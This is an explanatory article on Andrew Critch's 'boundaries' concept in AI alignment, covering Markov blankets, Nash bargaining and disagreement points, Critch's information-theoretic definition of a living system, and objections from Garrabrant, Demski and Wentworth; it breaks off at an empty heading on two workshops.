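# Boundaries and membranes in AI alignment

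## Markov blankets, and why Critch thought bargaining theory needed boundaries

In AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems act in ways people can accept, a boundary is a physical or informational layer that approximately separates the inside of a living system from its environment. Cell membranes and national borders are both boundaries in this sense. Some writers prefer the word "membrane". The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the concept in July 2022 in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the first of a series of posts on LessWrong. He argued that theories of rational agents leave boundaries out, that mathematics can describe them, and that powerful AI ought to respect them. The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple took up the idea as a possible safety specification for AI, and participants in two workshops in 2024 tried to develop it.

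The mathematics Critch reached for comes from statistics and predates all of this.

### Causal graphs and Markov blankets

A causal graph shows each variable of a system as a point, with an arrow from X to Y wherever X directly affects Y. X is then a parent of Y, and Y a child of X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas connection and the knob's position determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame and whether there is meat on the grill determine how well the meat cooks. The encyclopedia's grill works perfectly, but suppose this one has a valve that sticks and an igniter that sometimes fails, so that the parents of the gas level and the flame make some outcomes more likely without guaranteeing them.

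Someone who cannot see a gas burner's flame can use the position of the knob to guess how high it is. But once that person has read the gas level off a gauge, the knob's position adds nothing, because the knob affects the flame only through the gas. Flame height and knob position are therefore conditionally independent given the gas level, meaning that when the gas level is fixed, the probability of any combination of the two is the product of their separate probabilities.

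A Markov blanket, a term the computer scientist Judea Pearl coined in 1988, is a set of variables that separates what is inside it from everything else. Once the blanket is known, no variable outside it gives any more information about what is inside. In a causal graph, the blanket of a single variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For the flame in a gas grill, the parents are the gas level and the igniter, the child is whether the meat is cooked, and the child's other parent is whether the meat was on the grill. The last variable is needed because raw meat suggests that the flame was out only if the meat was on the grill. Once these four variables are known, the gas connection and the knob give no more information about the flame.

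Real systems leak, so it helps to have a measure of how far a blanket falls short. Conditional mutual information is the number of bits that one variable still tells about another once a third is known:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\sum_{x,y,z}p(x,y,z)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y\mid z)}{p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)}$$

The conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. If Y is still a fair coin flip once Z is known, and X reveals the result, the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. If X matches the result only 60% of the time, whether the coin lands heads or tails, it is about 0.03 bits. Z is an approximate Markov blanket between X and Y when this quantity is small, and Critch's later formal definition of a living system uses this approximate version.

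The neuroscientist Karl Friston had already applied Markov blankets to living things. His free energy principle states that an organism must minimise an upper limit on how improbable its sensory states are in order to hold together. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018), which Friston co-wrote, holds that every living system has a Markov blanket made up of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* places a cell's blanket in structures such as the receptors on its membrane and the actin filaments of its skeleton. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues dispute the inference from a statistical property to a physical border.

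### What counts as a boundary

Critch's examples of boundaries in *«Boundaries», Part 1* include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network, the separation between two social groups, and a national border. He writes that each is a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings and "carves reality at the joints", so the layer's existence is not entirely a matter of the system's own opinion. Critch (2023) describes boundaries more briefly as "the approximate causal separation of regions" in a physical space or an abstract one such as cyberspace.

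Critch insists that he does not just mean a social norm. In his example, Alex would like to hug his boss in a culture where people ask before touching one another. The norm of asking first is a protocol for crossing the boss's personal space, and the boundary is the separation that the norm protects. This distinction is clear for skin, which keeps things out whatever anyone believes about it, but much less clear for a border, which in many places is a line that people have agreed to treat as a wall. One commenter asked how Critch would recognise a spurious boundary, which Part 1 gives no test for, and offered software patents and badly drawn national borders as candidates.

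Critch describes the concept as almost the same as the boundary in Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames, a formal way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment. He wanted the concept to cover things that hardly act as agents, such as a country whose government is at odds with itself, and to allow for boundaries that bend or open over time.

### The gap in bargaining theory

The technical argument of Part 1 starts from a familiar problem in game theory, which is that repeated games have too many equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose two players meet repeatedly, earning 3 each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. If they are patient, they can settle into permanent cooperation, or into a cycle in which both cooperate for three rounds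 and then one exploits the other in the fourth, for averages of 3.5 and 2.25. The exploited player accepts this because refusing would lead to endless defection, which earns only 1 per round. Theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. Critch objects that with so many equilibria, the theory can't be used to predict what players will do or to decide what they should do.

Bargaining theory tries to choose among the possible agreements. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash asked what an agreement between two rational people should look like, and imposed a few conditions. The agreement should leave no alternative that both would prefer. It should stay the same if options the parties would not have chosen disappear. Parties in symmetrical positions should do equally well. He proved that only the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains meets his conditions. A party's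 gain is the difference between what it gets from the agreement and what it would get at the disagreement point, which is the outcome without cooperation. The main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, and also measures gains from the disagreement point.

Neither rule works without the disagreement point, because utility has no natural zero. A utility function records which gambles a person prefers to which, and Nash notes that if *u* represents those preferences, so does *au + b* for any positive *a*. Adding a constant to someone's utilities changes none of their choices, but it would change the bargain if we multiplied raw utilities. Suppose Ann and Ben divide $100, each valuing money dollar for dollar, with *x* as Ann's share. The product *x*(100 − *x*) is largest at an even split. If we add 30 to Ann's utilities, the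 product becomes (*x* + 30)(100 − *x*), which is largest when she gets $35. The zero therefore has to come from outside the utility functions, and the disagreement point provides it.

Ann and Ben now each have a workshop that will bring in $20 if the talks fail and nothing if they succeed. If Ann's fallback is *a* and Ben's is *b*, the Nash solution maximises (*x* − *a*)(100 − *x* − *b*), which gives Ann (100 + *a* − *b*)/2. Their fallbacks are equal, so she gets $50. Suppose Ben then credibly threatens to burn down her workshop if there is no deal.

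| | Ann's fallback | Ben's fallback | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | $20 | $20 | $50 | $50 |
| Ben threatens, at no cost to himself | $0 | $20 | $40 | $60 |
| Ben threatens, and arson would cost him $5 | $0 | $15 | $42.50 | $57.50 |
| Each threatens the other, at no cost | $0 | $0 | $50 | $50 |

Ben can benefit from the threat without setting a fire. It gets him a larger share whenever carrying it out would hurt him less than it would hurt her. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same figures here. If both make threats, the split returns to where it began, but each would now lose a workshop if the talks collapsed.

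Critch points out that the formulas treat the disagreement point as a constant, although in real life people can change it. In his example, which is the reverse of Ben's, someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation, and the other party has them arrested instead of quietly going home. What happens after the talks therefore depends on what happened during them. A fallback stays fixed only if something protects it. For many people, a home and the norms that let them do as they like there provide that protection.

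Nash's 1950 paper already included the protection. As a simplification, it considered only cases where neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, which nearly describes two parties with intact boundaries. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations where threats matter. Each party chooses a threat, and the result of carrying out both becomes the disagreement point. It is therefore a little strong to call the concept missing from game theory, but the 1953 method rewards whoever can do harm at the least harm to themselves, as Ben does in the table. Critch proposes a different disagreement point, the outcome in which the parties walk away and leave each other alone.

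Adam and Ehud Kalai's "coco" solution doesn't assume a constant disagreement point. Critch has reservations about it because it requires utility that the parties can transfer to each other. One commenter replied that money would work if the stakes are small enough for utility to be roughly linear in money. Another doubted that this holds in the cases that matter most, such as superintelligent systems dividing up the resources of the cosmos.

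### Where the protection comes from

Critch proposes finding the fallback in a given case by asking what protections exist before the negotiation starts. If a physically strong boundary separates the parties, as when Ann's workshop is fireproof, each can disengage and use its own resources behind it. Failing that, a convention may protect the boundary, such as a law against arson. A commenter compared this to the economist David Friedman's account of property, in which people refuse even a small tribute that would be cheaper to pay than to fight, because the existing line is the one each side expects the other to defend. If there is neither a physical barrier nor a convention, Critch asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing who owned the workshop and who could burn it down. If so, he suggests, they may already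 count as having agreed, even if they have never communicated.

These sources of protection differ a good deal in strength. A wall stops even people who don't know about it, while a hypothetical agreement restrains only people who are persuaded by the reasoning behind it. Critch labels this part of the post "research ideas", and he does not derive the boundary-based fallback from axioms, as Nash did for his product rule. Nothing in the argument makes the fallback fair, either. If Ann's grandfather took the land under her workshop from Ben's grandfather, protecting the workshop also protects her hold on that land.

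Critch ends the post with larger cases. He observes that wars are mostly about violating existing boundaries and drawing new ones, and he thinks that whether AI will cause human extinction depends very much on whether the boundaries around human bodies, minds and territories hold.

### Two objections from the comments

A reader named Jan objected that Critch had ignored a lot of existing research. Jan pointed to dozens if not hundreds of papers by Friston and his colleagues on the importance of boundaries to living systems, and to the field of autopoiesis, which studies living things as systems that continually produce and maintain themselves. Critch agreed that this literature existed but answered that its insights had not made their way into economics and game theory. That seems a fair defence, since the post's title and summary are limited to utility theory and bargaining, and the standard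 bargaining solutions still took the disagreement point as given.

Thomas Cederborg raises a more fundamental objection, which is that some people trying to agree on what an AI should do have no fallback they would all accept. In his example, Steve believes it is a moral imperative that heretics suffer as much as possible, and he counts most people as heretics. He will reject any fallback in which the AI leaves heretics alone, while Bob, a heretic, will reject any in which it tortures him. Gregg shares Steve's outlook but defines heresy differently, so he and Steve each demand the other's punishment. Cederborg argues that no veil of ignorance will give these people a common fallback unless it changes them into different people.

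Most of Part 1 still holds despite this, because a disagreement point is simply what happens if the talks fail, and it doesn't need anyone's approval. If Bob lives behind a wall that Steve cannot breach, then "everyone goes home" is a stable fallback even if Steve detests it, and if no deal would leave both men better off, they stay home. The same is true of a convention that somebody enforces. Householders can rely on the law against burglary even if burglars don't endorse it.

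The objection does count against the idea of a fallback that everyone has implicitly agreed to, but how much depends on what the veil of ignorance hides. John Rawls, the philosopher who made the device famous, had it hide people's moral convictions as well as their social position. Behind that veil, someone who might turn out to be either a zealot or a heretic has an excellent reason to vote against torture. Cederborg would answer that this voter is no longer Steve. Critch does not specify in Part 1 which veil he has in mind.

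It matters more for AI than for Ann and Ben. People may have no wall that holds against a sufficiently powerful AI, and a convention protects them only if the AI keeps to it. The fallback is then whatever the designers build in, and they cannot justify it by saying that everyone would have agreed. They could still defend it on other grounds, which is more or less what Cederborg does. He concludes that disappointing Steve is unavoidable, and that an acceptable AI must give each person meaningful influence over the preferences it adopts about them. One Steve and one Gregg are enough to rule out unanimity. Cederborg is less convincing when he also claims that any fallback would be completely unacceptable to a large number of people, because his only evidence is the long history of belief in deserved damnation.

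Critch's index to the *«Boundaries» Sequence* moves from this gap in utility theory to effective altruism, and then to AI alignment and existential risk. In Part 2, Critch discusses effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He traces several of its problems, including burnout, workplace romances and plans for a "pivotal act" (a drastic unilateral step meant to make the world safe), to a habit of overlooking the boundaries of social systems. Effective altruists usually judge a cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. Critch suggests they might replace "tractability" with "approachability", though he says he is not sure how the movement should change.

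## Critch's definition of a living system, step by step

Part 1 gave examples of boundaries but no test for telling real ones from spurious ones. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch gets closer to a test by defining a living system in terms that are measurable in principle. It is a part of the world in which a boundary approximately separates an interior from everything else. The boundary has active features, which carry influence outward, and passive features, which carry it inward. The boundary and the interior together make decisions that keep the system going, including its decision-making.

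Critch wants the definition to apply to individual people and to humanity as a whole, because he hopes AI will respect the boundaries of both, but a bacterium is an easier example to picture.

### Dividing up the world

Critch starts by treating the world as a Markov chain, a process in which the past affects the future only through the present. The state W is a complete description of the world at one moment, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. Critch acknowledges that this leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but he doesn't think this makes the concept useless.

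He then factors W into four variables:

- The viscera, V, are the state of the system's interior.
- The active boundary, A, consists of the boundary features that the viscera mainly control. An observer can interpret them as the system's actions.
- The passive boundary, P, consists of the boundary features that the environment mainly controls. An observer can interpret them as perceptions.
- The environment, E, is everything else.

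For a swimming bacterium, V includes the chemistry inside the cell, A the turning of its flagella, P the state of the receptors on its surface, and E the water around it, along with the rest of the universe. Together, the four variables have to account for everything without counting anything twice, but they don't have to correspond to separate regions of space.

Features are harder to sort into A and P when the viscera and the environment both influence them, and Garrabrant doubted that the split is natural. Critch replied that the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, could measure how much each side controls a given feature.

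### Which influences can cross

The definition restricts which variables can directly affect which others from one time step to the next. A prime marks the next step.

| From | to V′ | to A′ | to P′ | to E′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | yes | yes | no | no |
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| P | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E | no | no | yes | yes |

Only four of the sixteen arrows are missing. The environment has no direct effect on the viscera or the actions, and the viscera have no direct effect on the environment or the perceptions. For example, sugar in the water affects a bacterium by binding to a receptor. The receptor alters the chemistry inside, the chemistry changes how the flagella turn, and the flagella move the cell through the water.

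Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, gives a human version, in which light activates a person's eyes and the eyes send information to the brain. In the other direction, people can't read minds, so they learn what someone thinks from that person's words and actions. Lakin concedes that the missing arrows exist in reality, since viruses in the air affect people in ways they can't control and brain waves spread into the surrounding space.

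Critch therefore requires the separation to hold only approximately, and he uses conditional mutual information to measure how far it fails:

$$\text{Infil}=\operatorname*{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfil}=\operatorname*{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

Infiltration is the number of bits of information that the present environment provides about the system's next viscera and action, to someone who already knows its present viscera, action and perception. Exfiltration is the number of bits that the present viscera provide about the next perception and environment, to someone who already knows the present action, perception and environment. Agg combines the values from all time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. Both quantities depend on a probability distribution over whole histories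 of the world.

Critch says the system has a perfect information boundary when both are zero. He calls the general case an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because influence goes out through A and comes in through P.

### A world of four bits

Suppose V, A, P and E are single bits that start as independent fair coin flips. At each step, the new perception copies the environment (P′ = E), the new action copies the viscera (A′ = V), and the new environment copies the action (E′ = A). The new viscera normally copy the perception, but with probability *q* they copy the environment instead, just as a toxin can seep through a bacterium's membrane without touching a receptor.

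Exfiltration on the first step is zero. P′ and E′ are copies of E and A, so anyone who knows E and A learns nothing more about P′ and E′ from V.

Only V′ matters for infiltration, because A′ is a copy of V. Someone who knows P but not E should expect V′ to match P with probability 1 − *q*/2, since a bit copied from E matches P half the time. That leaves *h*(*q*/2) bits of uncertainty, where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. If this person also learns E, no uncertainty remains when E and P are equal, and *h*(*q*) bits remain when they differ, which happens half the time. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore *h*(*q*)/2, so infiltration is *h*(*q*/2) − *h*(*q*)/2.

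| Probability *q* that V′ copies E | Infiltration on the first step (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 |

For any *q* strictly between 0 and 1, however, the four bits eventually become equal and stay that way. Infiltration is then zero because E no longer contains any information that P lacks, even though the viscera still copy the environment with probability *q*. The choice of Agg therefore matters a good deal, since with *q* at 0.1 the maximum over time is at least 0.05 bits and the long-run average is zero. The example also shows that although a missing arrow guarantees zero infiltration, infiltration can be zero when the arrow is present.

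A very similar measure predates Critch's. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) used I(S′; E | S), where S is the state of the whole system, to measure how far a system is from "informational closure". Loosely, a system is closed if one can describe it without referring to its environment. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) traces that idea to a 2006 paper by Bertschinger and others.

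The two measures treat perception differently. In the four-bit world with *q* = 0, with V, A and P as the system, the older measure gives 1 bit because P′ is a fresh copy of E, which can't be predicted from V, A and P. Critch's infiltration is 0 because it doesn't include the prediction of P′. By his measure, an organism can therefore constantly take in new information and still have a perfect boundary. That seems right for living things, which need to sense new information to survive.

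### Decisions as predictions

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines a decision rule as any function that takes V, A and P and returns a probability distribution over V′ and A′. The environment is not one of its inputs. A decision rule doesn't have to involve deliberation, though Critch gives the example of one that updates beliefs based on perceptions and then picks an action with nearly the highest expected utility.

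The description error measures how badly a rule predicts what the system does, not whether the system does well. For example, a moth that circles a lamp until it is exhausted is making poor choices, but a simple rule may predict them almost perfectly.

Critch assumes only that this error is zero exactly when the rule agrees with the true transition probabilities. Those probabilities can depend on E, but the rule's predictions can't. If the two agree everywhere, the next interior and action don't depend on E once V, A and P are known, so infiltration is zero.

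A short calculation shows how large the error must be when infiltration isn't zero. One of the error measures Critch suggests is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra surprise, in bits, that someone suffers on average by predicting with the rule instead of the true probabilities. Write X for the pair (V′, A′), Z for the triple (V, A, P), and *r* for the rule. Then:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(X\mid Z,E)}{r(X\mid Z)}\right]}_{\text{error of the rule}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(X\mid Z,E)}{p(X\mid Z)}\right]}_{\text{infiltration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(X\mid Z)}{r(X\mid Z)}\right]}_{\text{zero or more}}$$

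The infiltration term doesn't contain *r*, so no choice of rule can reduce it. The last term is also an average KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero when *r*(X | Z) equals *p*(X | Z). The best possible rule's error at a given step therefore equals the infiltration at that step. *Conditional Mutual Information Constrained Deep Learning for Classification* (2023) proves the same identity for neural networks that classify inputs.

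In the four-bit world with *q* = 0.1, the best rule for the first step predicts that V′ will match P with probability 0.95, and its error is 0.05 bits. A rule that was certain of a match would have infinite error, because it would give zero probability to a mismatch, which happens one time in twenty. A rule's error can also exceed the minimum if the rule must belong to a limited family, such as neural networks of a certain size, or if the same rule must be used at every time step.

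### Decisions that keep the rule valid

The last part of the definition is circular. The system's decisions must perpetuate all four of its defining properties, and one of those properties is that its decisions perpetuate all four.

Critch handles this by adding up a rule's description error over time and calling the rule a good fit if the total is small. Suppose the rule is that a bacterium swims towards sugar. If the bacterium follows sugar into bleach, it bursts, and the rule no longer describes what the fragments do. A rule can fit well over a long period only if the boundary stays mostly intact and the system's own choices don't destroy it. The circularity is harmless because an observer only has to check the definition, by proposing a rule, following the system forward and seeing whether the rule still works.

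Critch includes self-preservation in the definition because systems whose decisions help them survive tend to last longer, and so are more common.

Critch also defines a mirror image, the situation rule, which predicts the next perception and environment from A, P and E without using the viscera. By the same calculation as before, the error of the best possible situation rule equals the exfiltration. Critch says when a situation rule keeps working, the environment "is sufficiently hospitable", and he suggests this as a definition of having a niche.

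That condition is too weak on its own. A pond that freezes every winter may be entirely predictable until it kills the bacterium. Critch's full condition for survival also requires that neither rule do much damage to the future validity of either one, so the bacterium mustn't ruin the pond or be destroyed by it.

### What the definition leaves open

Anyone applying the definition has to choose the factorisation first, because the formulas measure a proposed boundary but don't find one. In the four-bit world with *q* = 1, infiltration is a full bit, because the viscera always copy E and ignore P. If we swap the labels, so that the old E is the passive boundary and the old P is the environment, infiltration falls to zero and exfiltration stays at zero. Relabelling alone takes the system from having no protection against its environment to having a perfect boundary.

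The length of the time step matters just as much. With *q* = 0 and the original labels, the boundary is perfect from one step to the next. But if an observer looks only at every second step, information from the environment has time to pass through P and reach V between observations, so E appears to set V directly. Infiltration and exfiltration are then both 1 bit. Critch mentions that later work could add a parameter for the resolution of time but doesn't consider this crucial. Krakauer and colleagues seem closer to right in calling the choice of time scale critical. They doubt that anyone can know the right variables or time scale in advance, and propose trying many divisions and keeping those that pass their test.

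Critch also leaves open which family of rules to consider. If very simple rules count, a stone seems to qualify, because the outside world affects its interior almost entirely through its surface, and the rule "stay the same" will predict it well for centuries. Critch's formal conditions don't require a way of correcting errors, such as the mechanisms that keep an animal's internal state steady. Krakauer and colleagues want an individual to have one, partly to separate living things from merely physical ones.

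Critch also doesn't say how much error is too much. Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, ran into this problem when trying to find agents in unlabelled simulation data. Zarncke's program groups variables that carry information about one another, then tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, tolerating a small leak. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. When the simulated agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, the program quickly merged them into one, because they were not independent under a strict tolerance. It would also treat separate solar panels as a single agent if they all responded to the sun in the same way.

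Even this was an easier problem than the one in Part 3a, where the four variables describe everything in the world, which is more than any observer could record. Critch leaves until later the simplified versions of the variables that an organism might hold in its head.

### How it differs from active inference

Critch's definition most closely resembles active inference, Friston's theory that organisms perceive and act to keep their free energy low. After finishing his second draft, Critch came across Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's *Active Inference* (2022) and was encouraged to find that it divides an organism from its surroundings in almost the same way as he does. He had started from scratch with Pearl's causal graphs because he couldn't tell from Friston's writings what counted as a decision, an inference or an action.

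Critch rejects the claim that organisms minimise free energy, on three grounds. One is his view that many organisms are better described as satisficers, which settle for something good enough, than as optimisers. He gives no examples, and the point is hard to test by observation because a theorist can usually redescribe a satisficer as an optimiser that takes into account the effort of searching further.

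He next objects that the theory leaves out gains from bargaining. Organisms that reach an agreement can save energy and spend it on other goals, however idiosyncratic. This wording seems to confuse two kinds of energy, since Friston's free energy is a statistical quantity that an animal can't save by resting. The objection still has some force without the word "energy". Two neighbours who stop guarding against each other have time for music, and a theory in which everything serves to reduce surprise has to explain their interest in music too.

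Critch's deepest disagreement with Friston is about what persists. Critch thinks real organisms exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers, and he doubts that low surprise explains their existence. A sailor in a freak storm may be very surprised and still make decisions, while a heavily sedated patient meets few surprises and makes none. A defender of Friston could answer that sailors who keep meeting freak storms don't survive long enough to keep making decisions. Critch's KL error also measures surprise, but it is the surprise of an observer trying to predict the organism, whereas in active inference it is the organism's surprise at what it senses.

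### How it differs from Cartesian frames

Critch describes his formalism as a lot like a Cartesian frame extended through time. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair. A frame can be drawn as a grid, with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's, and the resulting world in each cell. Critch adds a sequence of time steps and splits what Garrabrant calls the agent into viscera and boundary.

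The two also discussed terminology. In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), Garrabrant distinguishes sorting the world's objects into inside and outside from factoring the world's possible states into independent parts. Sorting atoms works fairly well for Canada, but an algorithm or a meme has no particular atoms. Garrabrant proposed reserving "boundary" for sorting objects and "frame" for factoring states. Critch objected that he also needed "boundary" for social boundaries, which are often hard to describe in terms of particles. He suggested calling the two operations "partition" and "factorisation" instead, and Garrabrant agreed. In those terms, V, A, P and E are a factorisation, so a group of friends can have a boundary even if they live on different continents.

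## Whether a Markov blanket can pick out an agent

Critch's formulas measure how leaky a boundary is once somebody has divided the world into viscera, active boundary, passive boundary and environment. In November 2023 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published an argument, credited to Sam Eisenstat, that Markov blankets can't provide such a division for anything that reacts to its surroundings by moving.

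### The grasshopper

Demski starts with a causal graph of the physical world in which each variable describes one small region of space at one moment. A Markov blanket is a set of these variables. If an animal sits still, or moves in a known direction at a known speed, we can list the regions its skin will occupy and use them as the blanket. Demski's counterexample is a grasshopper that may hop left or right depending on what it senses. The list has to be the same whichever way it hops. If the listed regions enclose both landing spots, they also enclose empty air, and if they enclose neither, the grasshopper ends up outside them.

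Waiting to see which way the grasshopper hops doesn't help, because a blanket is defined by the probabilities of the variables before we observe them. Once we know every variable's value, none of them gives us any more information about the others, so any set of variables would count as a blanket. Drawing a graph with one variable for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is, doesn't help either, because we would have to pick out the grasshopper before we could look for its blanket.

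John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski was considering only "structural" blankets, which are sets of points that cut the graph in two. The general definition requires only statistical independence, and the variables in a blanket can be any functions of the underlying ones. The temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is at the time, is one such function.

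For example, suppose the grasshopper is equally likely to land in the left cell or the right cell, and equally likely to be hungry or full. Reading only the left cell turns up air half the time, so it gives half a bit about the grasshopper's hunger on average. Reading both cells gives the full bit but always includes a cell of air. Let G be the contents of whichever cell isn't air. G gives the full bit, contains no air, and reveals nothing about which cell the grasshopper landed in.

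Demski accepted the reply and added a note to his post saying that the argument had needlessly assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. But Wentworth thought part of the argument survived. He reasoned that anyone who knows which function of the variables forms the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is, so the simplest version of the theory is incomplete. Demski disagreed, and G supports his view because we can define it without knowing where the grasshopper landed. The definition does require a way to tell grasshopper from air, which is easy with two cells and much harder in a meadow. When another commenter proposed describing the grasshopper by its age, hunger and distance from interesting smells, someone asked how an AI would locate those properties.

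Demski also saw a problem with Wentworth's solution. A blanket that doesn't come from the causal graph may lose its causal properties, which Critch needs in order to speak of inputs and outputs. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, X affects Y if setting X from outside would change Y. Setting the contents of one cell has a fairly clear meaning, but setting a function of many variables can be ambiguous. For example, we could set a room's average temperature to 20 °C by heating it evenly or by making one half freezing and the other very hot, and the people inside would fare very differently. A commenter suggested accepting only those high-level variables for which interventions on the detailed model translate consistently into interventions on the simpler one. That sounds like the right requirement, but nobody in the discussion showed how to apply it to a grasshopper.

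Another commenter pointed out that Critch's boundary is already a function of the whole state of the world, so it can move. Demski answered that Critch's construction allows leaks, so it isn't strictly a Markov blanket. He also asked what conditional independence would mean if the choice of boundary variables depended on the state of the world, and guessed that the answer would amount to Wentworth's. That guess seems correct. Infiltration and exfiltration make sense for any functions of the world's state, including G, so the original argument doesn't apply to Critch's definition. The definition still has the drawback Demski described, because the formulas measure information while the arrows in Critch's diagram are meant to be causal.

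### Active and passive parts, and the clock

Critch requires the combined values of his four variables to match the states of the world one to one. Taken literally, this means that any viscera can occur with any skin and any weather. If a bird eats a grasshopper, the viscera variable needs a value such as "none", so there must also be a possible world in which the grasshopper is hopping with no viscera.

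Garrabrant called *«Boundaries», Part 3a* his favourite thing on LessWrong in the past year, but he objected to the part of this one-to-one match that divides the boundary into active and passive parts. He would let the two parts overlap. The active part would be the smallest part of the boundary that carries all the information from the viscera, and the passive part would be the smallest that carries all the information from the environment.

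Critch's answer, the Shapley value, would assign every feature to either the active or the passive boundary. With two contributors, each one's share is the average of what it accounts for alone and what it adds to the other. Critch doesn't specify what to divide up, but it could be bits of information. Suppose a person's state of mind accounts for 0.2 bits of the variation in the width of their pupils, the light outside accounts for 0.5, and the two together account for 1. The mind adds 0.5 bits to what the light accounts for, so its share is (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35 bits. The light adds 0.8 bits to what the mind accounts for, so its share is (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65 bits. The light's share is larger, so the pupil belongs to the passive boundary.

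This did not convince Garrabrant, because some features will seem to be under the control of both sides or neither, such as a staircase light with a switch at each end. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, one switch's position gives no information about the light, but both positions together determine it, and the Shapley value gives each switch exactly half. The choice of label matters because Critch's formula treats the effect of light on the pupil as ordinary perception if the pupil is passive, but as infiltration if it is active.

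Garrabrant also disliked the idea of a thing persisting through a single line of time. He thinks that time and boundaries are both mostly about which things screen off which others, so a theory of boundaries should not take time for granted. Critch did not address this in his reply. *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety* (Lakin, 2023) lists how to replace physical time with logical time as an open question. Logical time is roughly the order in which computations depend on one another. For example, if someone runs a perfect simulation on Monday of a decision that Alex will make on Tuesday, then in physical time the decision is in the environment a day before Alex makes it.

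Critch touches on such cases when he discusses functional decision theory, in which an agent regards everything that runs its algorithm as itself. He observes that this moves the problem of drawing boundaries from physical space to the space of algorithms but does not solve it.

### Whether the blanket is in the world or the model

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* is about Friston's followers, but part of its argument applies to Critch. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is a feature of a statistical model that scientists use to work out which variables they can ignore, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Friston's followers have used blankets to argue about where the mind ends and to support the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth as a self-regulating system.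 Bruineberg and colleagues answer that Pearl's mathematics can't establish such conclusions by itself. The conclusions depend mostly on added metaphysical premises, which need their own defence.

Beck and Ramstead, who work in Friston's tradition, concede much of this in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). They write that a blanket indicates a possible way of dividing a system in two, "and nothing else".

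Critch avoids the worst of the problem. He states his extra premise, that the system makes decisions which keep it going, as part of the definition, and he doesn't infer from the existence of a blanket that an organism is reasoning about its environment. His variables also describe the world itself rather than a simplified model of it. But he expects boundaries to have a special role in bargaining because their meaning is relatively objective, so that different parties can check it. Two parties who divide the world differently can calculate different amounts of infiltration without either making a mistake. Critch therefore needs a reason to think that observers will settle on the same division. They nearly always do for grasshoppers, which gives him some support, but they often disagree about the borders of countries and have fought many wars over them.

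### What the decision-making condition excludes

Rocks have clear boundaries too, and often keep them for longer than animals do. One writer on LessWrong suggested that an agent's boundary should let through a moderate amount of information, with a minimum to exclude rocks and a maximum to exclude noise. A commenter doubted that rocks are so robust, because a hammer destroys a rock while a person hit with one is injured but survives. A hammer blow can also kill a person, though people do heal from injuries and rocks don't.

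Critch's own safeguard is to require that some decision rule keeps predicting the system well. If any rule counts, this condition excludes nothing that has an intact boundary, not even a cubic metre of air in the middle of a field. The air's outermost layer can serve as the passive boundary and the next layer in as the active boundary. Physical influences take time to travel, so over a short enough time step nothing outside can directly affect the active boundary or the interior, and infiltration is zero. The best rule's error equals the infiltration, so some rule predicts the air's behaviour perfectly and will keep doing so as long as the laws of physics stay the same.

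Limiting the rules to simple ones would exclude the swirling air, but as the limit tightened, it would exclude a grasshopper long before a rock. A comparison with what would have happened otherwise seems to be missing. If we scrambled a grasshopper's movements for a week, it would probably starve, whereas a rock's survival doesn't depend on anything it does. Critch's phrase "sufficiently self-preserving choices" suggests such a comparison, but his formulas don't include one.

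### The two workshops

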